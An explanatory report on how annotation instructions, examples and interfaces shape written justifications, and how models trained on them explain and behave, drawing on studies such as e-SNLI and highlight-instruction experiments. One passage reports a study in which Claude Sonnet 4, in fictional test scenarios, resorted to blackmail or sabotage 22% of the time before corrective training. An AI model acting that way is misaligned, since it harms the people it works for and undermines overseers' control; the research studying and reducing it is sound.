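# How Instructions for Written Justifications Shape What Trained Models Learn to Explain

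## What written justifications are and how models learn from them

A written justification is a reason recorded in a training dataset alongside an answer, a score or a choice. It might identify the words that make a film review negative or explain in a sentence why one reply is better than another. Ordinary datasets hold only inputs and correct outputs. Models trained on data with justifications often learn to give reasons of their own. Both people and language models write justifications, following instructions on what to produce. Researchers have only partly worked out how much those instructions matter, and in particular whether changing them affects only the reasons a trained model gives or also its decisions.

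One pair of sentences illustrates how the instruction can matter. In natural language inference (NLI), the task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis (labeled entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) gave annotators a premise in which a speaker gets sick of winter because everything looks so dead, and the hypothesis "I'm so sick of summer."

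A writer told to mark the words that matter most will probably mark "winter" and "summer". A writer given the label "contradiction" and asked to justify it in a sentence might write that the speaker is complaining about winter, not summer. Jiang and colleagues instead had annotators choose the label themselves and then justify it. About 65% of the choices were contradiction and 35% were neutral. One annotator who chose neutral pointed out that the same person may still complain about summer's heat. The annotators who chose contradiction also had different reasons. One assumed that both sentences referred to the same season, while another guessed that anyone who hates winter for its dead foliage probably loves summer.

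The two marked words fit all of these readings. The sentence written to defend a supplied label records one reading and omits the neutral one, even if its writer would have picked neutral.

An instruction, in this broad sense, includes the wording of the request, the examples, the required format, the limits of the interface and the checks a justification must pass before the research team accepts it. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle personal information, has several of these parts. Annotators tick boxes for whether each of two responses leaks or omits information, pick a preference on a five-point scale, and then justify it in a text box, citing what would feel invasive or unnecessary to the person whose data is at stake. They see an AI-generated comparison only after submitting their own. An audit prompt then marks down justifications that are vacuous or give specifics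 about only one response. Annotators therefore have reason to mention something specific about both responses, whether or not both affected the choice.

### Kinds of justification

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), the standard survey of the older datasets, reviews 65 of them and finds three main types of content: highlights, free text and structured text.

A highlight is a justification made by marking words of the input. It is stored as a row of ones and zeros, with one digit for each token (a word or piece of a word). When several people mark the same text, the team has to merge their marks. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) uses two versions of a hate-speech dataset, one with every word that anyone marked and one with only the words that everyone marked. Some labels can't be justified by marking words. For example, the reason for labeling a comment as not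 a personal attack is that it contains nothing offensive. Wiegreffe and Marasović advise checking for such cases before asking for highlights.

Free text is a reason in the writer's own words, usually a sentence or two, and it can draw on knowledge that the input lacks. In one of the review's examples, a race dog runs on a track in the premise and around his yard in the hypothesis. The justification is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", a fact that neither sentence states. Structured text is also natural language and differs from free text mainly in its stricter instructions. The writer may have to build a chain of facts, or join phrases from the input with a small set of permitted connecting expressions.

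Those types cover reasons for a label, but language models that write long replies required other kinds. A critique is a written account of the faults in a model's output, such as a wrong year in a summary. A preference justification is a written reason for choosing one of two responses to the same request. A step label is a judgment of one step in a written solution. It is the least detailed of the three, because an annotator who marks the fourth line of an algebra problem as wrong records where the reasoning fails but not why.

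Models also write justifications under a constitution, a written statement of the principles they should follow. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic produced such data for its Claude models. A model drafts a reply to a user who faces an ethical dilemma, then rewrites it using the relevant part of the constitution. The model's prompt serves as its writing instructions.

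More than 90% of the datasets in the 2021 review relied on human annotators, but dataset papers rarely printed the instructions given to annotators and summarised them instead. The summaries vary in wording. Some say annotators marked words "justifying" the label or "supporting" it, and others say words "essential" or "useful" for it. Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that such differences in wording change what people mark. The missing instructions also make the datasets harder for later users to interpret. For example, two teams disagreed about whether the highlights in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, capture all of the evidence or only a sufficient part of it.

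Quality checks varied just as much. For CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, the browser checked that the annotator had highlighted a word and written at least four words that were not copied from the question or the answers. One version of the dataset gives "rivers flow trough valleys" as the justification for 529 different questions, probably the work of one person. For VCR, a set of questions about images, annotators had to pass a qualifying exam, saw good examples, and received feedback every 48 hours. Their justifications average 16 words, and almost none repeat. The tasks also differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the checks, but it suggests that a length check alone does little to ensure quality.

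Wiegreffe and Marasović also object to the common shortcut of having annotators defend a label that came from someone else. An annotator who doubts the label can offer "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". They prefer that the same person supply both the label and the reason. Failing that, they want a checker question to show whether the annotator agrees with the label. They also want authors to publish instructions verbatim. Documentation remains thin. ExNLP Datasets, the live table that accompanies their review, gives the number of annotators for only six of its 29 free-text datasets, and just a few of the gaps are due to automatic collection.

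### Three routes into training

The simplest way to use a written justification is to train a model to imitate it. Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on example inputs paired with desired outputs. The training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the desired words more probable. If the desired outputs include reasons, the model learns to write similar reasons. The procedure does not check whether a reason played any part in producing the answer.

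A justification can also feed a reward model, which is a model trained to score outputs. The usual raw material is a large set of comparisons in which people chose one of two responses. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same request, the standard formula is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the choices people made. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model then practises writing responses that the reward model scores highly.

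RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists honesty, tone, length, the annotator's psychology and the interface among the things that a single score combines. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, warn that reward models also pick up labelling artefacts and unintended biases. Written reasons are one proposed remedy. They can serve as input, so that the reward model uses a critique when it scores a response, or as a target, so that it learns to write the reason as well as the score. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to preferences between trajectories, a common form of feedback in robot learning. If people prefer trajectories in which a robot moves slowly, and those also happen to be the ones with a red cup on the table, a reward model cannot determine from the comparisons alone which of the two mattered.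 A short reason can supply that information, and the paper found that adding reasons significantly reduced this sort of confusion.

The remaining route is to use a verdict to filter other data. A team might train only on solutions in which every step is labeled positive. Teams often combine filtering with imitation. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025), GPT-3.5 wrote reasons for items from 18 datasets, and the researchers trained a smaller model, Llama 2 7B, on the reasons that led to correct answers. This type of filter still lets through bad reasons that happen to lead to a correct answer.

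Wiegreffe and Marasović found that researchers use human justifications not only for training but also as the standard for grading a model's explanations, meaning the reasons a trained model gives for its own output. The instructions given to annotators can therefore shape both the training data and the test. A model that has learned the annotators' phrasing habits will score well when its explanations are compared with more text by the same annotators.

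### Four links

Between an instruction and the conduct of a trained model there are four separate links, each with its own question.

- Instruction to justification: do writers produce different reasons when the instruction changes?
- Justification to explanation: does a model that trains on different reasons give different reasons itself?
- Justification to behaviour: does it also answer, refuse or choose differently?
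- Explanation to behaviour: do the reasons that the model gives correctly report what influenced its output?

Evidence that an instruction changed what annotators wrote does not show that it changed which responses they preferred. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) limited preference justifications to one or two sentences, and they average 215 characters. Its predecessor, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), set no such limit, and its justifications average 483 characters and discuss more qualities of the responses. The instruction therefore shaped the text, but it may not have shaped the choices. The guidance for the earlier dataset told annotators to focus on substance, and only 5.9% of their justifications discuss style. *HelpSteer2-Preference* takes this as a sign that the guidance worked. It may have, but an annotator who was swayed by neat formatting and knew that the team wanted substance would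 have written the same kind of justification.

Models can learn a style of explaining in much the same way. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trained models to reproduce the style of individual annotators, one of whom often used words like "domain" and "overlap". A model could pick up such a habit from written justifications and repeat it in its explanations without any change in its labels.

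*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that written justifications can change how a model explains its choices with little change in its behaviour. The researchers wrote three constitutions with the same five rules and trained a copy of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, on each. One constitution gave no reason for the rules, another said that the rules bind the model because the constitution assigns them, and the third derived the other rules from one of them, loyalty to America. Asked why they had made a choice, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution and the model with the patriotic rationale cited outcomes for America. Yet the three models differed little on tests of misalignment, honesty and capability. The study used one small model and ran this training only once per constitution, so it could have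 missed a modest effect on behaviour, but the models' explanations clearly differed.

Other work has found a large effect on behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail or sabotage, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on examples in which the assistant resisted the temptation reduced this to 15%. When the examples also tended to include active reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The two studies are compatible because Khursheed and colleagues varied which reason, if any, was given for a rule, whereas Kutasov and colleagues varied how much good reasoning the model saw in the responses it imitated. The extra instructions used to produce the better responses may also have improved them in other ways. Neither study establishes that a model acts on the reasons it writes down, since it can behave better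 after training on good reasons and still act on something else.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

That last link rests on the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) set out in its now usual form. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, or if it resembles one that a person would give. It is faithful if it correctly reports what influenced the model's output. Training a model to imitate human justifications rewards plausibility but doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

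A counterfactual test changes the part of the input that an explanation cites and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. In an invented example, the premise is "A man is cooking at a stove" and the hypothesis is "A man is sleeping". A model outputs "contradiction" and explains that nobody can cook and sleep at the same time. Most readers would accept this explanation. The test replaces the premise with "A man is snoring in bed". If the model still outputs "contradiction", the cooking did not determine the label. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, a dataset of justifications for NLI, note that in their sentence pairs "sleeping" appears mostly in hypotheses that contradict the premise, so a model could learn to react to that word and ignore the premise.

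In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted words into a model's input until its output changed, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned those words. One model labelled the hypothesis "A tall person in a suit" as neutral. When they inserted "blue" before "suit", the model changed its label to contradiction and gave the explanation "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour. They found insertions that changed the label but went unmentioned in the explanation for up to 37% of the NLI test pairs, depending on the model. They concede that an inserted word might change the output indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the sentence.

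Explanations can still be useful despite failures like these. Jacovi and Goldberg expected almost any method to fail somewhere, and proposed that researchers measure faithfulness by degree. One way is to give the explanation to a second model, a simulator, which has to predict the first model's answer to a changed question. The more the explanation improves the simulator's predictions, the more faithful it is judged to be. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) builds on this approach, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used it to find that models' explanations help predict their behaviour. The latter paper warns that the results depend on which changes the tester picks, and criticises random word insertions for producing irrelevant or incoherent text. It takes its changed questions from real entries in existing datasets that differ from the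 original in only a few features.

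## How wording and interface change which words annotators highlight

Highlights make it easy to compare instructions, because every annotator chooses from the same words. In 2022 two research teams published experiments that kept the texts fixed and varied the instructions. Both used mostly film reviews, and annotators had to justify a positive or negative label for each one.

### Seven requests for the same texts

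Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, took 100 items each from SST-2, a dataset of short film reviews labeled positive or negative, and CoS-E, a dataset of commonsense questions with five possible answers each. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw each text with its correct label or answer and marked every word 1 if it was important and 0 if it was not. Three workers annotated each item under each instruction.

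Four of the instructions were vague. They asked workers to mark either "words" or "parts" of the text that either "support" the label or are "critical for predicting" it. Earlier datasets had used similar phrases. Two more instructions asked for "parts" that "support" the label and added four worked examples, which marked either as few words as possible or whole phrases. The seventh instead told workers to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the label.

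| Instruction | Words marked, SST-2 | Words marked, CoS-E | Stop words among them, SST-2 | Stop words among them, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support | 36% | 32% | 21% | 17% |
| Words critical for predicting | 29% | 43% | 17% | 24% |
| Parts that support | 32% | 30% | 24% | 17% |
| Parts critical for predicting | 38% | 36% | 27% | 19% |
| Words whose removal lowers confidence | 21% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
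| Parts that support, short examples | 36% | 33% | 24% | 16% |
| Parts that support, long examples | 45% | 38% | 28% | 24% |

The removal test produced the shortest highlights on both datasets, with the fewest stop words (common words such as "the" and "is"). The long examples also had the intended effect, raising the share of marked words from 32% to 45% on SST-2 and from 30% to 38% on CoS-E compared with the same wording and no examples. The short examples didn't shorten highlights.

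The four vague wordings gave different results, but Chiang and Lee found no meaningful link between the wording and the results. "Words critical for predicting" drew the fewest marks of the four on SST-2 and the most on CoS-E, where it drew more than even the long examples did. Chiang and Lee give no margins of error, and with three workers per item some of the variation is probably noise.

These workers were also unusually careful. In an earlier trial, Chiang and Lee admitted anyone with an approval rate above 80% on past tasks, and about 17% of the CoS-E submissions marked no words at all, despite a warning that such submissions would be rejected. For the comparison of instructions, they hand-picked workers after a ten-task pilot open only to people with an approval rate above 95% and more than 5,000 approved tasks. In a less selective project, carelessness could easily outweigh the effect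 of the wording.

### How much annotators agree

Two people who mark few words will agree about most of a text by accident, since both leave most words unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of words on which two annotators agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each marks 30% of the words. By chance they would both mark 9% and both skip 49%, so p_e is 58%. If they actually agree on 79% of the words, kappa is 0.21/0.42, or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Krippendorff's alpha has a similar scale and works for any number of annotators. It compares the observed disagreement D_o with the disagreement expected by chance D_e, as 1 − D_o/D_e.

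On SST-2, Chiang and Lee's workers agreed with one another most under the removal test. Examples did not increase agreement, though long examples clearly changed how much people marked. Highlights from the removal test also agreed fairly well with those from most other instructions. Chiang and Lee suggest that words that pass the test tend to be a subset of those people mark under other instructions.

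Most of these patterns disappeared on CoS-E, where agreement was generally higher. Its questions are shorter than the reviews, and Chiang and Lee expect people to share common sense more than taste in films.

### Six instructions and a disabled mouse drag

Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, recruited 332 people to read the same ten film reviews, which total 2,254 words. Participants chose the label themselves and then highlighted the words that supported it. In the first phase, each participant received one of six instructions:

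- The baseline asked for the most important words and phrases that suggest the review is positive (or negative).
- A second version added that participants should select only words and phrases that would suggest the same sentiment in other reviews.
- A third added a target of 10% to 20% of the words to the baseline.
- A fourth gave the same target and showed a running count of the percentage selected.
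- A fifth came from an earlier dataset. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had asked for the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film, or not to see it.
- The last came from a 2020 dataset by Sen and colleagues and asked for "ALL" words and phrases that would suggest the label.

The median participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, depending on the instruction, and the differences were not statistically significant. Participants given the same instruction differed far more from one another. Under the wording from Zaidan and colleagues, a quarter marked less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter marked more than 18.2%.

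Sullivan and colleagues also counted how many people marked each word and compared the counts between instructions. The counts correlated at 0.91 to 0.95 with 18 people per instruction, but only at 0.56 to 0.65 with random groups of three. The highlights in a dataset with three annotators per text therefore depend heavily on who took part.

The interface had a much larger effect. In the first two phases, participants could drag the mouse across a phrase to select it. In the third phase, some had to click each word separately. They could still select any words, but the median share selected fell from 14.2% to 5.7%. It fell to 4.5% when the instruction also asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases".

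Three groups of 18 people marked words in a review that calls its film the "worst movie I have seen". The first group could drag to mark text, the second had to click, and the third had to click and was asked only for words. Everyone marked "worst", but nine people in the first group marked the whole phrase, compared with three in the second and one in the third. Adjectives made up 37% of the marked words in the third group and 17% in the first.

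Participants agreed almost unanimously on the labels, but alpha for the highlights was only 0.28 to 0.35 under every ordinary instruction in the first two phases. The highest average, 0.38, came from the group that had to select individual words by clicking. People find it easier to agree on a single word such as "worst" than on where a phrase should end, but single-word highlights include less context.

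In the second phase, some participants also had to mark words that counted against the label they had chosen. The median participant marked 3.5% to 4.8% of the words this way, and alpha for these highlights was lower (0.19 to 0.26). Ordinary highlighting leaves such words unmarked, as if they had no bearing on the label.

In two of the three versions, over 70% of participants marked the same word as both positive and negative at least once. In "not very interesting", for example, the whole phrase counts against the film, while "interesting" alone counts in its favour. The wording of the instruction seemed to affect some choices. A scathing review warns "Madsen fans" not to be drawn in by the actor's brief appearance. Seven of 18 people marked "Madsen fans" as positive in each of two versions, but only two did so when the instruction asked for words that would mean the same in other reviews.

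### What kind of change makes a difference

Replacing words in the instructions with near-synonyms had little effect on what annotators highlighted in either study. A concrete test, examples of long highlights, and the effort it takes to select a phrase had larger effects. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the interface matters more than the wording, but they tested only some kinds of wording, which did not include the removal test. Chiang and Lee did not vary the interface.

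The instruction about other reviews is also a fairly concrete test, but it barely changed how much people marked. This may be because Sullivan's participants could scan a whole review and stop when they liked, while Chiang and Lee's workers had to judge every word. Sullivan's participants also all saw a tutorial with animated examples, which may have influenced them more than the changed sentence did.

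The study also had only 18 people per group, and individuals differed so much that it could easily have missed a true difference of three or four percentage points between instructions. The percentages from the two studies aren't directly comparable, because full reviews contain plot summaries and other neutral material that short ones lack.

Longer guidelines may also have effects that a single sentence does not. In their original guidelines, Zaidan and colleagues told annotators that they need not "mark everything" and could skim plot summaries, but Sullivan and colleagues used only the sentence that defined a highlight.

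For *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with highlights, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues later hired people to mark all of the evidence in some of the same film reviews. The new highlights cover 19.1% of the text in a set of 50 reviews, while the original highlights cover 7.5% in a set of 150. The two sets may not contain the same reviews, and different people did the marking. The new annotators also annotated six trial reviews, which the team compared with its own annotations. The word "ALL" had no clear effect on Sullivan's participants, so the trial and the team's checks may have contributed to the difference.

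DeYoung and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71 for film reviews, far higher than Sullivan's alpha of about 0.3, but their figure is inflated because they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own marks.

### The choice of instruction can change which method wins

Researchers use highlights to grade explanation methods, which score how much each word of an input influenced a model's output. Chiang and Lee tested whether the grades depend on the instruction. They trained BERT, a widely used language model, to classify SST-2 reviews and applied five methods to it:

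- Gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's numerical representation.
- Smooth Gradient averages that sensitivity over several noisy copies of the input.
- Integrated Gradient adds up the sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one.
- Occlusion hides one word at a time and records how far the model's score for the correct label falls.
- LIME removes random sets of words and fits a simple model to the results.

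For each review, a method selected as many words as the annotators had marked on average. Its score was its kappa with the annotator who agreed with it most, averaged over the 100 reviews.

Gradient scored between 0.39 and 0.42 under all seven instructions. Integrated Gradient ranged from 0.34 with the long examples to 0.47 with the removal test. For the same model and methods, a researcher with highlights from the removal test would rank Integrated Gradient first of the five, while one with highlights from the long examples would rank it third, behind Gradient and Smooth Gradient at 0.41.

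The removal test is likely to favour methods that remove words, because annotators who apply it judge roughly what Occlusion measures in the model, which is what changes when a word disappears. An annotator who has seen long examples may highlight all of "one of the best films of the year". Hiding "of" would probably not change the model's output much, so Occlusion would leave it out and score lower against that annotator's highlights. An annotator who applies the removal test would also leave out "of".

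On SST-2, Occlusion rose from 0.26 with the long examples to 0.34 with the removal test, and LIME rose from 0.27 to 0.33. These gains are modest, and Occlusion did equally well with "parts that support". It always scored below Gradient. On CoS-E, both Occlusion and LIME had their lowest scores under the removal test, while Gradient and Smooth Gradient had the highest scores under every instruction. Chiang and Lee suggest that the CoS-E model's decisions may have been hard to explain because it gave the right answer only 48.5% of the time.

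All of these scores measure plausibility, since they compare a method with people. DeYoung and colleagues added two measures of faithfulness. Let m(x) be the probability that a model assigns to its chosen answer given the text x, and let r be the words that the explanation picks out. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r),

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

If the words influenced the output, removing them should lower its probability a lot, and keeping only those words should lower it only a little. A faithful explanation therefore has a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score.

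The two kinds of measure can rank methods differently. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with attention weights, which a model uses to combine information from different words. Attention matched human highlights better (0.42 against 0.28, where 1 is a perfect ranking), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.19 against 0.13). LIME again has an advantage because the test, like LIME itself, removes words and measures how the prediction changes.

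The instruction to annotators can affect even these measures. In the simplest version, DeYoung and colleagues remove as many words as annotators highlighted on average in that dataset, so an instruction that doubles the average highlight length also doubles the number of words removed.

### How models learn from highlights

Zaidan and colleagues were early to use highlights in training. For each highlighted passage in a review, they made a copy of the review without that passage. They then trained a classifier to be less confident in its label for the copy, since some of the evidence was missing.

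Their classifier was a support vector machine, which learns a weight for each word. If w is the list of weights and x records the words of a review, then a positive value of w·x means a positive review. Let y be +1 for a positive label and −1 for a negative one, and let v be the copy. The requirement for each highlight is

y(w·x − w·v) ≥ μ(1 − ξ),

where μ is the desired drop in confidence and ξ is an allowance for falling short of it. Training minimises

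½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ_i + C_contrast Σ ξ_ij.

The first term keeps the weights small. The second penalises errors on the reviews themselves, and the third penalises highlights whose removal changes the score too little. The constants C and C_contrast set the balance between the penalties.

With 1,600 training reviews, this method raised accuracy on 200 test reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlights on half of the training reviews were enough to reach 91.7%. A single careful annotator, who was also one of the authors, made all of the highlights used in training.

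Later work applies a similar idea to neural networks under the name explanation regularization. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, write the quantity to minimise as

L = L_task + λΦ(r̂, r).

L_task is the usual penalty for wrong answers, r̂ contains the importance scores that an explanation method assigns to the words, and r is the human highlight as a row of ones and zeros. Φ measures the mismatch between r̂ and r, for instance as the average absolute difference, and λ sets how much that mismatch counts.

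The formula shows how an interface could affect a model. If annotators can drag, r may contain ones for "I" and "have" in "worst movie I have seen", and training pushes the model to treat those words as important. If they have to click, r will more often contain zeros there, and training pushes the model to give those words less importance. The older method has a similar weakness, because when the copy lacks the whole phrase, the classifier can meet the requirement by giving weight to any of the phrase's five words.

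Joshi and colleagues found that explanation regularization made little difference on test data from the same source as the training data, but often helped on other data. They trained on SST, the collection behind SST-2. In one of the better configurations, accuracy stayed at about 94% on SST but rose from 90.7% to 92.0% on Amazon product reviews, from 92.1% to 94.6% on Yelp restaurant reviews, and from 89.8% to 95.5% on long film reviews.

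The method also improved transfer between two NLI datasets. The best configuration raised the score on the unseen dataset from 46 to 55 out of 100. Other configurations lowered performance, and one cut accuracy on long film reviews to 74.7%. All these figures are averages of three training runs.

No published study appears to have trained otherwise identical models on highlights gathered under different instructions, so the evidence that instructions affect a trained model's decisions is indirect. Some of it suggests that the effect on accuracy may be small. Zaidan and colleagues simulated a "lazy annotator" by randomly discarding some highlights in every review. The results were about the same as when they kept all the highlights on only some of the reviews, which had worked nearly as well as the full set. However, random deletion doesn't change the kinds of phrases that are highlighted,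 whereas disabling the mouse drag shifts the highlights towards adjectives.

Joshi and colleagues replaced the human highlights with automatic ones that marked any word found in a general list of sentiment words. The automatic highlights sometimes worked better than human ones on the unseen datasets, but they did worse on artificial sentences designed to test particular skills, such as handling negation. Marking roughly the right words may therefore be enough for judging sentiment, but it is less likely to be enough for tasks in which the evidence is a whole sentence or a relation between two sentences.

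### What highlights cost and what they do to labels

In Sullivan's study, labeling and highlighting took about 2.5 times as long as labeling alone, and marking words for both sides took about 3.8 times as long. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that highlights are worth collecting only if they help more than labeling 2.5 times as many examples would. Joshi and colleagues report that using annotators' time for highlights improves performance on unseen data more than using it for additional labels.

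Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, found a much smaller increase in annotation time. Their workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search query, on a four-point scale. One version of the task asked only for the judgment, while the other also required workers to paste in a passage of two or three sentences from the page to support it. Workers who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 27 seconds per task without the passage and 29 seconds with it.

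The studies measured different things. Finding one passage is less work than marking phrases throughout a review, and Sullivan's participants read only ten reviews, so none reached 20 tasks. Kutlu's experienced workers were also slower at first, particularly when they had to supply a passage. They made up only 8% of workers but produced about half of the judgments. People who found the task slow may have left.

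Requiring a justification also changed the labels. When judgments were reduced to relevant or not relevant, individual workers matched expert assessors 65% of the time without a passage and 80% with one. Agreement between workers rose from 0.61 to 0.79 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Both comparisons used only the labels, not the passages. Kutlu and colleagues had suspected that finding a believable passage for a random answer takes about as much effort as doing the task honestly, which would leave little reason to cheat.

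Experienced and inexperienced workers both did better when they had to supply a passage, so a difference in experience doesn't explain the gain. Pay might explain part of it, because both versions paid five cents and some workers may have avoided the one that looked like more work. Kutlu and colleagues could not rule this out. Sullivan's participants had little room for a similar improvement because they already agreed almost completely on the labels.

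Requiring justifications can also make one label harder to give than another. A passage can show that a page is relevant, but no single passage can show that the rest of the page is irrelevant, and some workers typed "N/A" when they had no passage to quote. Kutlu and colleagues considered dropping the requirement for irrelevant pages, but worried that workers would then choose "not relevant" more often because it was less work. A justification rule can shift labels in this way, and a model trained on those labels will learn the shift even without seeing any justifications.

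## The rules behind e-SNLI and the explanations its models write

e-SNLI adds a written justification to each of about 570,000 NLI items. The items come from SNLI, an older Stanford dataset in which the premises are image captions and the hypotheses are sentences that crowd workers wrote to fit a given label. The labels therefore existed before anyone justified them, so the rules for justifications could not shift them in the way that Kutlu's rules apparently did. They could only shape the text. Camburu and colleagues describe their rules in unusual detail, and some of the writers' habits reappear in the explanations of models trained on their work.

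### The writing task

Writers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, and had to say why the label holds. They began by highlighting the words they considered essential. The limits on highlighting, and the amount they had to justify, depended on the label:

| Label | Where to highlight | What to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one word in the premise | Every part of the hypothesis that does not appear in the premise |
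| Contradiction | At least one word in each sentence | At least one element |
| Neutral | Only in the hypothesis | At least one element |

For neutral pairs, Camburu and colleagues allowed highlights only in the hypothesis, to stress that entailment runs in one direction and to keep writers from mixing up the two sentences. "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", but not the other way round, so a writer who mixes them up will justify the wrong relation. Camburu and colleagues believe that the highlighting limits for all three labels helped put writers in the right frame of mind. The limits also gave them a way to filter out wrong answers.

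Next, writers composed a justification from the words they had highlighted. They had to reuse at least half of these words with the same spelling, because a stricter rule might have forced them into ungrammatical sentences. They also had to use some words they had not highlighted, because a correct justification should state a link between the key words. In one pair, an adult holds a stick in the premise and walks away "empty-handed" in the hypothesis. The justification is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed", which takes words from both sentences and links them.

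Camburu and colleagues asked writers to focus on the less obvious elements and skip anything that both sentences share. They also wanted each explanation to make sense on its own. For example, they preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women", which is hard to follow without the sentence pair.

Finally, the browser rejected any justification that had fewer than three tokens or copied the premise or hypothesis. These checks were meant to block obviously bad answers before submission, since the quality of free text is hard to control.

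Later users can easily mistake the effects of these rules for facts about how people reason. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) notes that words shared by both sentences go unhighlighted, which makes some of the highlights unconvincing. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts e-SNLI's justifications into eight kinds of reasoning, one of which is pointing out that the premise doesn't mention something. Most justifications of this kind belong to neutral pairs, where the interface did not allow highlights in the premise, so they have very few premise highlights. *LiTEx* nevertheless treats such patterns as evidence of how different kinds of reasoning work.

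### Templates and errors

Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 random justifications by hand. A justification that gave k of the n required arguments scored k/n. They gave no credit for stock phrases wrapped around the premise and hypothesis, such as "Just because [entire premise] doesn't mean [entire hypothesis]" for neutral pairs or "[entire premise] implies [entire hypothesis]" for entailment. Such a justification could pass every automatic check, because it is long enough, copies neither sentence exactly, reuses the highlighted words and adds a few others.

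To find more of them, the team drew up a list of templates (56, according to Wiegreffe and Marasović) and searched the whole dataset for justifications with an edit distance below 10 from any template. This means that fewer than ten small changes would turn one into the other. About 11% of the justifications matched, or more than 60,000, and the team had them rewritten. Some copying remained, and *NILE* (2020), a later system that also trained on e-SNLI, dropped every training item whose justification contained the whole premise or the whole hypothesis, about 3% of the training set.

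The final error rates were 19.55% for entailment, 7.26% for neutral and 9.38% for contradiction. The paper also gives an overall rate of 9.62%, which is hard to reconcile with these figures because they average about 12% and SNLI has roughly equal numbers of pairs with each label.

Camburu and colleagues give two reasons why entailment was so much harder. Writers had an incentive to keep their answers short, so they often gave only one argument where several were necessary. In many entailment pairs, the hypothesis is also almost a subset of the premise, and writers simply repeated the hypothesis. If the premise were "Two brown dogs run along a beach" and the hypothesis "Two dogs run", a writer who skipped the shared words would have almost nothing left to justify.

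The instruction itself probably contributed to the gap. A writer who gave only one argument could lose credit on an entailment pair but not on the others, where one was enough. The difference is logical, because every detail has to follow for entailment to hold, while a single conflicting or unsupported detail rules it out. But it means the three error rates measure performance on tasks of unequal difficulty.

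A fairly small group of people also wrote much of the text. The 6,325 writers produced 86 justifications each on average, with a standard deviation of 403. These figures imply that the average justification came from someone who wrote almost 2,000 of them, so the busiest writers' habits must make up a large part of what a model learns.

The reasons still vary a good deal. Each pair in the validation and test sets has three justifications, and in a sample of 1,002 pairs, *LiTEx* found more than one kind of reasoning for 61.2%. The share was 78% for entailment and 48% for neutral. Each training pair has only one justification, so a model trains on one line of reasoning per pair, even though other writers might have given a different one.

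### Predicting first and explaining first

Camburu and colleagues trained models of two designs, both based on InferSent, an existing model that outputs only labels. InferSent turns the premise into a list of numbers u and the hypothesis into a list v, and combines them as

f = [u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v],

where |u − v| is the difference between the lists at each position and u ⊙ v is their product at each position. A classifier then predicts the label from f.

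The predict-first design adds a decoder, a component that writes the explanation one word at a time, also from f. Its output starts with the label as a word. During training this is the correct label, and afterwards it is whatever the classifier predicted. The decoder is therefore in much the same position as the human writers, who had to defend a label they had not chosen. Training minimises

L_total = αL_label + (1 − α)L_explanation.

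L_label penalises wrong labels, and L_explanation penalises the decoder for giving a low probability to the words of the human justification. The second penalty is much larger because it adds up over all the words, so a weight α between 0 and 1 balances the two. The team tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on the validation set.

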